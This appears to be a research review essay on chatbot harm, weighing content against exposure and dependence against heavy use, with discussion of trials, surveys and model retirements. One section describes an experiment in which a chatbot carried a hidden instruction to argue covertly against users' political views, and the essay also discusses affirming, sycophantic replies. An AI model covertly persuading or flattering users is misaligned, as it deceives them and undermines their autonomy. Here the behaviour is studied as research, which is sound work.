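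There is less evidence that the effect accumulated. If each conversation had added a little, the gap between the groups should have widened over the weeks. Participants did feel increasingly understood by the chatbot, and this feeling grew faster with the affirming one. But their greater readiness to ask the chatbot for advice, relative to friends and family, appeared early and then persisted. Other ratings after each session, such as how good participants felt, stayed flat or fell slightly.

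Among the people who had a chatbot, the trial varied the style of the replies but not the amount of use, so the difference between the affirming and neutral groups is an effect of content. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for advice daily for five days. The study varied whether the chatbot was personalised, not the hours of use, so the differences it found in how people sought advice and shared information are also effects of content.

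### Eight weeks of covert argument

A study of political opinion, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), tested more directly whether small influences add up. The researchers built their own chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states. Everyone used the chatbot for four weeks to get familiar with it. The researchers then randomly assigned some people to a version with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever this fit naturally into a conversation. The others kept the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

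Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 SD, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36 SD. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), but even its upper bound is far below 21.

Most of the covert group barely encountered the topic. After five weeks, only a third had seen basic income mentioned, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never encountered it. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect among people the argument reached was 0.068 SD, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

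If small influences accumulated, the effect should have grown from week to week, but it did not clearly do so. People whose earlier chats suggested more openings for the topic went on to have more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views moved no further. The effect may also have faded with time, since it was 0.099 SD among people who had had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey and 0.059 SD among those who had had one within a week. This difference would fit an influence that wears off between conversations, as a body clears some poisons, but Velez and colleagues ran the comparison after the fact and warn against reading it as causal.

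These results are evidence against the idea that a chatbot could quietly shift a country's opinions through passing remarks. The covert version also made people slightly more likely to say the chatbot was biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, so stronger attempts at persuasion might drive users away.

However, the experiment is a weak test of cumulative harm in general, because the covert group received so little argument. People in that group had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned basic income if the chatbot argued for it and 1.8 if it argued against it. The sentences that named it came to a median of 54 words per conversation. Multiplying these figures gives very roughly 100 to 160 words over eight weeks, compared with 212 in the single open conversation. The covert group got less argument overall, and only while talking about something else, so the experiment did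 not compare many small influences with one large one of the same total size.

The user who hears every day that friends can't be trusted might receive 1,800 such replies in six months. Those replies concern the user's own life and agree with what the user already suspects. The covert chatbot instead argued against people's views on a policy that few of them had brought up. People may well resist arguments like the chatbot's but welcome replies that confirm their suspicions.

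An earlier part of the same study suggests that some effects last long enough to build up. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot, which they instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. Opinion moved by 0.168 SD, of which 0.101 SD remained three weeks later. The effects might accumulate if people had such a conversation every week, but the experiment didn't test this.

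The covert group and the other groups sent about the same number of messages, so the study didn't test exposure in the sense of time spent either. Any difference between the groups was again due to what the chatbot said.

### A pattern of replies is still content

A supporter of the content-based model could accept this argument and still object that a pattern of replies is content too. A reviewer who read the user's six months of conversations would find 1,800 confirmations that friends can't be trusted and perhaps not one suggestion to phone a friend. On this view, the filter failed because it examined one reply at a time, and it should examine more of them together. In the notation used earlier, harm would be a function of the whole sequence of messages instead of a sum over separate ones.

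Reviewers could also look for patterns across users. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot says, so outsiders could detect it by sending the same prompts over time and comparing the answers. Two passing remarks about basic income look innocent in one person's history, but such remarks across a thousand histories would look like a campaign if they always opposed the user's own opinion.

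This objection largely succeeds. The claim that a filter can't detect the effect of a series of replies is true only of filters that score each reply separately, and developers don't have to build them that way. Much of what people describe as harm from exposure is harm from a repeated kind of content. But a longer transcript would not resolve three remaining issues.

Lost time is one harm that can occur without a harmful message. If someone gives up sleep for harmless role-play, a reviewer who reads the conversation will find nothing wrong with any of the messages. The timestamps would reveal the problem, but they record exposure rather than content.

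Harm also depends on the user's life offline. Two people could have identical transcripts but be harmed to different degrees because only one had a friend who could offer a different view from the chatbot's. This supports the combined model more than it supports a model based only on hours of use.

Harm may also come from repetition itself. If one reassurance is kind but 1,800 do harm, a rule about reassurance has to specify how many are too many, or at least how often the chatbot should offer something else. Such a rule combines the exposure-based and content-based models because it limits exposure to one kind of content. It would also target the harm more precisely than a cap on all use. Li and colleagues note that limiting the length of conversations would not address every way harm can build up.

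Exposure-based models also cover harm from personal details that accumulate over many conversations, which has little to do with the chatbot's replies. A user might mention an illness in March, an employer in May and a street name in July, each for a good reason. Each detail reveals little alone, but together they could let anyone who obtained the record identify the user and learn about the illness. Deleting old conversations would reduce this risk more than a filter or a time cap would. Keeping six months of conversations so that a safety system can look for patterns would increase it.

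The pure exposure-based model's stronger claim is that more time with the same chatbot does more harm. None of the trials described here can test this. Most of their comparisons were between different kinds of conversation. Liu and colleagues compared people who had an AI assistant with people who had none, and Ibrahim and colleagues included a group without a chatbot, but comparing some use with none can't show whether harm grows as use increases. A direct test would randomly assign people to spend more or less time with the same chatbot.

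## Dependence, and how it differs from heavy use

A person is dependent on a chatbot if they continue to need it or seek it out even as it benefits them less or harms them more. A freelance translator may spend five hours a day with a chatbot and drop it as soon as a better tool appears. Someone else may keep going back to a companion chatbot for half an hour every evening, even though it has become repetitive, costs more than they can afford and makes them late for work. Only the second person is dependent, although the translator has ten times the exposure.

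Many people who favour time limits worry about dependence, and hours of use are easy to count. But if hours are a poor guide to dependence, a daily cap will mostly restrict people like the translator and may never affect the other person.

### Heavy use, reliance, habit and attachment

One way to tell dependence apart from its neighbours is to imagine that the chatbot suddenly gets much worse.

| | What it is | What the person does when the chatbot gets worse |
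|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | A lot of interaction, for any reason | Uses it less |
| Practical reliance | Needing the chatbot to get a task done | Looks for another tool, and may struggle until they find one |
| Habit | Opening the chatbot automatically, for instance when bored | Keeps opening it for a while, then loses the habit |
| Attachment | An emotional bond with the chatbot | Feels sad, and may stay or leave |
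| Dependence | Seeking the chatbot despite falling benefit or rising cost | Carries on |

One person can fit several rows. The translator might also be fond of the chatbot. A habit becomes dependence if it starts to cause problems and the person still can't stop.

Some researchers study practical reliance by itself. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), ten South Korean workers who used chatbots frequently went without them for four working days and wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use one. The researchers chose people who relied on chatbots for tasks and deliberately excluded emotional reliance. Someone who misses a chatbot because a report is due is in much the same position as someone whose car is being repaired.

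Attachment can also grow without dependence. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which 89 people talked to a chatbot about things like stress and personal struggles for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks. They became more attached to it, but their self-reported dependence did not measurably increase.

### What is in a dependence questionnaire

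Researchers usually measure dependence with questionnaires. Most of these descend from older ones about gaming, phones or the internet, which in turn borrowed from the criteria for drug addiction. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, summarise six components of behavioural addiction proposed by the psychologist Mark Griffiths. Each has a close match among the statements that Suh and colleagues or Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, asked chatbot users to rate. In shortened form, they are:

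- salience, when the activity dominates someone's thoughts: thoughts about AI constantly linger in my mind;
- mood modification: I turn to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety;
- tolerance, or needing more for the same effect: I spend more and more time with AI;
- withdrawal: I feel uneasy, anxious or upset when I can't use AI;
- conflict with the rest of life: I lose sleep because I use AI too much;
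- relapse: I have tried to cut down and failed.

Only some of these statements identify dependence well. A person who keeps finding new uses for a chatbot will spend more and more time with it. A person who turns to it when anxious and feels better afterwards is benefiting from it. Losing sleep and failing to cut down are much harder to explain without dependence. If researchers simply add up the answers, though, someone can get a fairly high score mostly by agreeing with the harmless statements.

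Questionnaires about emotional bonds have a similar problem. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) lists the statement that an AI "plays an indispensable role in my emotional life" under emotional dependence. A happily married person could say the same about their spouse without needing treatment.

The official diagnoses for gaming suggest what a stricter test would look like. According to Shen and colleagues, the American psychiatric manual, DSM-5, lists nine criteria for internet gaming disorder and requires at least five within a year. The World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, has only three core features: impaired control, giving gaming increasing priority over other activities, and continuing despite negative consequences. ICD-11 is closer to the definition of dependence used here because it treats continuing despite negative consequences as a core feature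 rather than one of nine criteria. Researchers have not agreed on any such definition for chatbots.

### Does "AI addiction" turn ordinary use into an illness?

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, think the idea of ChatGPT addiction is premature. They point out that new technologies have often set off moral panics, and that researchers had already produced at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on substance use disorders. They argue that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment (trouble managing work, study or everyday life), and that research on chatbots has not provided it. If they are right, using the label anyway may lead people to receive treatment they don't need and governments to over-regulate a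 useful tool. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) raises similar doubts about the questionnaires used for social media.

Shen and colleagues reply that missing a real problem is harmful too. They analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments about addictive chatbot use. Users described conflict with other parts of their lives and relapses after trying to stop, both of which Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues say are poorly documented. Shen and colleagues sort the cases into three types: escapist role-play, companionship, and "epistemic rabbit holes" of questions and answers. They trace all three to what they call the AI Genie, users' ability to get exactly what they want with very little effort.

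This evidence shows that some people feel addicted and describe serious harm. It can't show how many there are, because the researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession". It also relies on people diagnosing themselves, and people use the word "addiction" loosely in everyday speech. In a survey that Kirk and colleagues cite, half of Americans said they were addicted to their phones.

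A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) compares chatbots to drugs, which many people use without becoming addicted but which destroy the lives of others. The analogy doesn't prove anything about chatbots, but it shows why millions of contented heavy users are not evidence that dependent users don't exist.

Suh and colleagues provide the best available hint of how common problematic use is, meaning use that is hard to control and interferes with other parts of life. They followed up 114 American adults a year after the five-week experiment. The average score for problematic use was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and almost a quarter of the participants disagreed with every statement. Only seven people averaged above the neutral midpoint, and nobody averaged as high as "somewhat agree".

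These figures probably understate the problem a little. The 35 people who didn't return for the follow-up were younger and more impulsive, and 74% of them had reported a mental-health condition, compared with 47% of those who stayed. Suh and colleagues also left out the original scale's statements about two of the best signs of dependence, anxiety when the chatbot is unavailable and failed attempts to cut down, because another questionnaire in the same survey covered them. Even so, the results support Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues' main point that most people who use chatbots, including many who use them often, do not have a problem that a doctor would recognise.

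### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, which is the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, as when people enjoy a restaurant and want to go back. But a smoker may get little pleasure from the twentieth cigarette of the day and still feel a strong urge to light it.

This distinction lets researchers look for early signs of dependence in people who have not yet been harmed. If someone likes a chatbot less each week but wants it more, they may be becoming dependent even if they still sleep well and see their friends.

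However, wanting without liking is not always a bad sign. Many people dislike going to the gym but are right to go because it benefits them in other ways. A study therefore needs to measure whether people enjoy the chatbot, whether they want it, and whether it does them good. The trial by Kirk and colleagues measured all three.

### The four-week trial

Kirk and colleagues wanted to vary a chatbot's relationship-seeking without changing anything else about it. Written instructions to "be warm" are unreliable because users can get a chatbot to abandon them, so the researchers used a steering vector instead. They found a direction in the internal activity of a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, that corresponds to relationship-seeking, then added or subtracted a chosen amount of it as the model wrote each reply. At −1 the chatbot was cold and formal, at 0 it behaved normally, and at +1 it was very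 warm and claimed to have feelings and experiences of its own. In simulated conversations where users asked the chatbot to change its manner, the steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, compared with about 4 points for models given written instructions.

The 2,028 British adults who signed up were each randomly assigned one of five chatbot settings (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), personal or political topics, and a chatbot with or without memory. After every conversation, they rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the chatbot was, and every Friday they answered questions about attachment. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

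In the first session, people found the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so the rise closed slightly more of the gap than the fall did. People never found the warm chatbots noticeably more helpful than the cold ones.

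Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly through separation distress, using one statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Averaged over the month, people with warm chatbots scored 6.04 points higher on this than people with cold ones. Scores rose over the four weeks in every group, and somewhat faster with the warmer chatbots. At the end of the month, people with warm chatbots were also 5.83 points more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. In the group that had only one session, the chatbot's warmth made no clear difference to this intention a month later.

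Friendships also become less exciting as they deepen, so falling excitement and growing attachment are not worrying by themselves. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this but note that people also felt less connected to the chatbot and less understood by it over the weeks, which is unusual in a deepening friendship.

Relationship-seeking made no difference to emotional health (0.00 SD, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and no clear difference to loneliness and social connection (0.04 SD). Immediately after a conversation, warm chatbots lifted people's mood slightly more, but this advantage shrank over the month.

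These health results compare warm chatbots with cold ones, so they show that warmth had no lasting benefit, but not whether talking to a chatbot for a month is better than not doing so. For that, Kirk and colleagues had to compare the month-long users with the single-session group. People who discussed personal topics for a month were no better off than people who had one session, while those who debated policy were slightly better off. But unlike the comparisons of warmth and topic, this one was not randomised, so it is much weaker evidence of cause.

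Engagement and the wish for future companionship, like attachment, peaked at moderate warmth, around +0.5. At +1, many people seem to have found the chatbot off-putting. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 sat at about +0.28, so making models slightly warmer would move them towards the peak.

### Is a quarter of the public becoming dependent?

The most striking number in the trial is that 23.0% of participants showed what Kirk and colleagues call signals of dependency formation. The researchers estimated two trends for each person, one for liking and one for separation distress, and sorted people by whether each trend went up or down:

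| | Separation distress rose | Separation distress fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% (the dependency-like profile) | 18.1% |

The table does not show that 23% of people become dependent on a chatbot within a month. It uses only the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking slipped by one point counts the same as someone whose liking fell sharply. The rise in separation distress also came mainly from the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good. Sadness at that loss is normal, and it would put many people in the top-left or bottom-left box even if they felt no craving.

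The comparison between groups is more informative, because people were assigned chatbots at random. Kirk and colleagues calculate that for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one extra person developed the dependency-like profile. Assigning people personal topics instead of political ones had the same size of effect. Giving people both a warm chatbot and personal topics, rather than neither, led to one extra case for every 11 people.

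Together with the reported odds ratios, these figures imply that about 25% of people with warm chatbots had the profile, compared with 21% of those with cold ones. The share was about 27% among people who discussed personal topics with a warm chatbot, and 18% among those who debated politics with a cold one. So nearly a fifth of people showed "signals of dependency formation" after a month of debating government policy with a chatbot designed to be unfriendly. Most of the 23% probably reflects the crude classification and the approaching end of the study. The extra 9 percentage points from warmth and personal topics are harder to explain that way.

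The measure of sadness does seem to capture something real, since people who chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot had scored 65.6 on it, compared with 35.9 for those who left straight away. But the trial could not test whether people keep seeking the chatbot, which is the central feature of dependence, because participants followed a fixed schedule and the researchers paid them for their time. Kirk and colleagues say that the results look less like addiction than like displacement, in which an activity that does little good takes time from better ones.

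The trial gives some support to both models of harm. Warmth is a feature of what the chatbot says, and changing it changed how attached people became. This supports limits on content, though a filter for harmful messages would have nothing to block. The trial also supports the exposure-based model, because the warm chatbots' disadvantages appeared only with repeated use, and a rating from the first session would have made them look better than they turned out to be.

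### Young adults: how often matters more than how long

Milton and colleagues surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. They asked people directly whether they felt dependent on AI, and 74 agreed. The researchers then calculated how strongly this feeling correlated with different aspects of use, where 0 means two things are unrelated and 1 means they rise together perfectly. The correlation was 0.53 for frequency of use, 0.35 for how much a person's use had changed over time, and only 0.17 for the length of a typical session. People who felt dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, while the others did so several times a week.

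In one picture of dependence, someone consults the chatbot about every small decision. Thirty conversations of two minutes each would take only an hour a day and would never trigger a reminder to take a break after a long session.

Even the survey respondents who said they were dependent mostly disagreed with the statements in the standard questionnaires. Their typical rating of "I rely too much on AI chatbots" was 2 out of 4. Milton and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires don't capture how young people experience dependence.

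Another explanation is that people were using the word in a broader sense. When the researchers asked about dependent behaviour, they mentioned that people can be "dependent" on glasses, to avoid suggesting that dependence is always bad. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship, and many of the rest may have meant that they relied on AI for work or study. If so, the link with frequency is not very surprising, because people often use the tools they rely on.

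Some of their comments describe dependence in the stricter sense. A student said that having AI do their schoolwork had reduced how much they learned, and a programmer noticed their coding skills fading. Another person felt almost helpless without a chatbot, even though they knew they could learn new things without one. These people kept using AI despite seeing its drawbacks, so practical reliance can become dependence without any emotional bond.

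### Early signals over a year

Suh and colleagues measured why people used AI in August 2024 and whether they had problems with it a year later. People with stronger motives of any kind, including purely practical ones, tended to report more problematic use. Using AI for emotional purposes, such as managing feelings, accounted for about 60% of the link between the earlier motives and the later problems, and frequency of use accounted for 18%.

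This seems to contradict Milton and colleagues, who found that dependence was more strongly linked to frequency of use (0.53) than to using AI to manage feelings (0.35). The two teams were probably measuring different problems. In Milton's study, young adults who called themselves dependent were mostly describing practical reliance, which goes with frequent use. The scale that Suh and colleagues used covers absorption, secrecy and lost sleep. One of its ten statements, about turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, overlaps with the measure of emotional use, but removing it didn't change the main result.

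Suh and colleagues measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first. People may turn to a chatbot for comfort and then lose control of their use, or they may lose control and then need comfort. With only 114 people, the percentages are also very rough.

The follow-up also provides evidence about exposure. A year after the experiment, people whom the researchers had asked to use a chatbot daily for emotional conversations scored 1.68 for problematic use, compared with 1.52 for people who had carried on as normal. A difference this small could easily be chance. Five weeks of encouraged use does not seem to have led many people to become dependent, though the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

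### Teenagers: what became secondary

In their study of Reddit posts, Namvarpour and colleagues define dependence among teenagers by "what became secondary" to the chatbot rather than by hours of use. One user was on it almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another kept choosing it over studying for upcoming exams.

This definition suggests questions a parent could ask, but it can miss harms that other people can't see. One user's grades and attendance would have looked fine, but the user felt no happiness about doing well in several hard classes because they were thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke.

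Some of the costs were financial. One user kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable, and another considered spending money they didn't really have. A dependent user's willingness to pay may show only how much they want the product, although economists usually treat it as a sign that the product is valuable.

Like the posts that Shen and colleagues collected, these accounts show what dependence can look like but not how common it is. The software that selected quotations for Namvarpour and colleagues was even instructed to prioritise quotations about dependence and difficulty stopping.

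### When a companion changes or disappears

Companies sometimes test by accident how much people need a chatbot, when they change it or take it away. In early 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play, which had been a subscription feature. According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), companions that used to flirt back now replied bluntly, "let's change the subject". The paper treats the update as a natural experiment, in which an outside event roughly takes the place of random assignment in a trial. Since users didn't choose the change, self-selection can't explain their reaction in the usual way.

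*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that users reacted by describing their companions as "lobotomized", and that some wrote about suicidal thoughts. It cites a Harvard Business School working paper that tracked posts about mental health on the Replika forum, which had 60,000 members. These posts rose from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. The update very likely caused the increase, but it is less clear how many people it harmed, since a few distressed users can write many posts and most users never post.

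OpenAI's GPT-4o is a larger example. In August 2025 the company made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the standard menu, then restored access for paying users after an outcry. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that OpenAI then announced it would end developers' access to GPT-4o in February 2026, and that users campaigned to keep the model under the hashtag #keep4o. Some users saw the model as a particular individual. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes a user whose companion was called Rui: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

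The evidence is mixed on whether the campaign was grief over a lost attachment, as *Empathy Is Not What Changed* interprets it, or a rational assessment of what the new model could do. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes a comment from a Japanese user who had cried all morning and another from someone who found the new model worse at reasoning. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts from the campaign by theme. Only 15% were about personal experiences with GPT-4o, and these included creative work and practical help as well as companionship and the loss of a relationship. Other common themes were trust in OpenAI, organising the campaign and users' rights. Many people were apparently angry, as customers often are, that a company had withdrawn a product they paid for.

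Even real grief is evidence of attachment, but not necessarily of dependence. People grieve when a friend moves abroad without having been addicted to the friendship. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a lonely user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot over more than a year. When an update made it colder, the user felt rejected, grieved, and stopped using it altogether. The paper classes this as emotional dependency, but a dependent person would have kept using the chatbot after the benefit fell.

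Other users fit the definition more closely. Namvarpour and colleagues report that one had a panic attack on waking up to find the site down, and that another built their own version of the platform because they couldn't bear to wait for access to return. Companies can also make it harder to leave. Shen and colleagues quote the message that Character.AI showed in 2025 to people deleting their accounts, which listed "the love that we shared" among the things they would lose.

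Whatever we call it, the distress is real, and users may have to deal with it alone. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) points out that when a company retires a model, every user loses it at once, often without warning. Friends who would comfort someone after a death or a break-up may laugh at grief for a chatbot. This gives companies a good reason to announce changes early and phase them in. It is also a problem for strict time limits and sudden bans, because the people they upset most may include those the chatbot was helping most.

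But being upset at first doesn't show that someone is worse off in the long run. Ex-smokers often feel terrible in the first week. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which paying regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants made them less lonely and more sociable. Those users had agreed to stop, and most were probably not mourning a companion, so the trial doesn't show what happened to people who lost Rui or a Replika. To find out, researchers would have to follow such people for months after the loss and see whether they recovered, found other company or looked for another chatbot.

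## Heavy use, displacement and self-selection

The heaviest users of chatbots tend to be worse off than other users. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* that very heavy use, such as that of the top tenth of users, was associated with more signs of emotional dependence and less socialising. Lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot in the first place, so the same pattern could appear even if the hours did no harm. Someone who favours time limits may therefore be wrong to conclude from it that the hours cause the damage.

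### What a chatbot can displace

Displacement is the loss of sleep, company or other activities to time spent with a chatbot. The size of the loss depends on what the chatbot replaces. A user who gives up an hour of television has probably lost little, but if the chatbot replaces a weekly dinner with a sister, both the user and the sister lose something.

A chatbot can also save people time while reducing their contact with others. Someone who needs a recipe could call their mother and end up talking for half an hour about a cousin's wedding. If they ask ChatGPT instead, they get the recipe in a minute but miss the conversation. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* raises two possibilities. AI might free up time that people then spend with friends, or it might take over tasks that used to involve other people, removing the brief exchanges that help people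 feel they belong.

A daily time limit might lead someone to resume a dinner with their sister that chatbot use had displaced, but it would not affect someone who asks ChatGPT ten one-minute questions a day that they used to ask colleagues.

### Three explanations for one correlation

Suppose a survey finds that heavy users are lonelier than light users. Chatbot use may have made them lonely, loneliness may have led them to use chatbots, or a confounder may have caused both. Night shifts could do so, because someone who works them sees less of their friends and may chat more with an AI. These explanations make different predictions about what happens when something changes:

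| Explanation | If a heavy user cuts down | If a heavy user makes new friends |
|---|---|---|
| Use causes loneliness | Loneliness falls | Use may stay the same |
| Loneliness causes use | Loneliness stays the same | Use falls |
| Night shifts cause both | Loneliness stays the same | Use stays the same |

A time limit makes heavy users less lonely only if their use causes loneliness. If loneliness causes heavy use instead, a limit takes away something lonely people have chosen, possibly because it helps.

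More than one explanation can be true. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, writes that the results suggest loneliness may lead people to seek company from chatbots, which may make them lonelier over time.

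If loneliness and chatbot use each increase the other only weakly, the feedback soon dies out. Suppose that each extra point of loneliness leads to 0.2 extra points of chatbot use, and each extra point of use leads to 0.2 extra points of loneliness. One point of loneliness then adds 0.04 points, which in turn add 0.0016. Loneliness would keep growing without limit only if the two effects multiplied to one or more.

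Following people over time also shows only which change came first, and the first change does not always cause the second. Night shifts might increase someone's chatbot use within a week but make them lonely only after several months. The increase in use would then come before the loneliness without having caused it.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The best-known trial in this area came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups of about 109, each combining one of three ChatGPT modes (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with one of three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.32 minutes a day for 28 days, or about two and a half hours in total. Phang and colleagues, who analysed the same trial, counted 31,857 conversations, or just over one per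 person per day.

In the revised version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report that neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

The researchers randomised the mode and the topic, but participants decided for themselves how long to talk, so the finding about heavy use is as open to self-selection as a survey finding would be. Fang and colleagues measured how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but people's lives also changed during the month. Someone who fell ill in the second week might have spent more time with ChatGPT and ended the month lonelier because of the illness.

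The March 2025 version instead reported that voice chatbots seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, and that this advantage shrank with heavy use. Phang and colleagues' paper still makes a similar claim, that voice was associated with better emotional well-being "when controlling for usage duration".

Controlling for usage in this way can undo the benefit of randomising. Suppose ordinary people enjoy voice enough to chat for ten minutes a day, while only very lonely people type for that long. A researcher who compares people who use the AI for ten minutes a day will then be comparing ordinary voice users with very lonely text users, so voice will seem to protect people from loneliness even if it does nothing. Whether or not this happened in the trial, it is safer to compare the groups as the researchers assigned them, and that comparison showed no clear difference.

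The trial could easily have missed a small effect, though. Each mode had about 327 people, and a simple comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 SD. The effect of emotional topics in the four-week British trial by Kirk and colleagues was only 0.06 SD.

### OpenAI's analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use

Participants in a trial may not use a chatbot as they would at home, so Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary users of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. They ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for signs of states such as loneliness, vulnerability and dependence, without any person reading the text. They compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day.

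The classifiers detected more emotional signs in the power users' conversations, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of these signs. In a survey with 4,076 responses, however, power users answered much like everyone else. They were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group saw it as a friend.

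The gap between the classifier and survey results may partly reflect who answered. The survey appeared as a pop-up on the ChatGPT website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so some heavy voice users might never have seen the survey. The definition of a power user also covers both people who talk for hours every day and people who had one unusually heavy day, perhaps because something had gone badly wrong.

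This analysis shows why averages can mislead, though it can't show that heavy use causes emotional problems. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time. If heavy use seriously harmed one user in a thousand, that would be more than 400,000 people, but a trial with 981 participants would be expected to include only about one of them.

### A year on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adults in the United States who used Character.AI, where people talk to fictional characters, romantic partners and other personas. They surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They scored how large a part chatbots played in users' lives, how much users turned to them for companionship, and how much users confided in them.

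People who were heavily involved at the start tended to remain so, and those who were more involved a year later had slightly lower well-being. The indirect effect of initial involvement through later involvement was between −0.02 and −0.03 SD, depending on the measure. Once Zhang and colleagues accounted for later involvement, initial involvement had no significant association with later well-being.

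They then used a mediation analysis to test whether people had lower well-being because they saw less of others. This method splits the link between two variables into a part that runs through a third and a part that does not. People who scored 1 SD higher for chatbot involvement spent 0.17 SD less time with others in person, and each 1 SD less time with others was associated with about 0.14 SD lower well-being. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about −0.02 SD.

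Taken at face value, Zhang and colleagues' estimates imply that lower in-person contact explains about a quarter of the link between chatbot use and lower well-being. This doesn't support their conclusion that it is the main explanation. After they accounted for in-person contact, a direct association of −0.06 SD remained, three times the size of the indirect one. The direct association was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that it is zero.

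The direction is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as chatbot use and well-being. Two people could both report two hours a day with chatbots, ten minutes with other people and low well-being for different reasons. One might have got absorbed in role-play and stopped going out, while the other moved to a new city, knew nobody and turned to Character.AI for company. The correlations and their product would be the same in either case. A mediation analysis assumes an order of events and calculates how large each step would be if that order were right, but it can't check the order. If the researchers had also asked about in-person contact in the first survey, they could have seen whose contact fell after heavy use began.

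Zhang and colleagues tried to make up for the missing year by mixing the starting and final values to simulate chatbot use between the two surveys. The association with well-being stayed negative, which they take to mean that it is robust. But it weakened as they gave more weight to the starting value. So people's well-being was more closely associated with their current use than with their earlier use, which would also happen if unhappy people were turning to chatbots at the time.

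Only 37.1% of people completed the second survey, mainly because many had left Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them. Heavy users were less likely to return, and so were people with high well-being. Because the second survey missed many of the happier people, its lower average life satisfaction (4.41 out of 7, compared with 4.99 in the first) is not evidence that a year of Character.AI made people unhappy. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical correction for dropout, but it may not have removed all of the bias.

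Of the 439 users who returned, 108 (about a quarter) had stopped using chatbots, although they had no time limit.

### Evidence that chatbots help

Several experiments have found that chatbots make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. In one experiment from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), people talked to one of several chatbots for 15 minutes. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* reports that a deliberately useless chatbot had no effect, a helpful but unemotional one reduced loneliness a little, and a friendly, empathetic one reduced it about as much as talking to another person did. The friendly chatbot also reduced loneliness in a study where people talked to it daily for a week.

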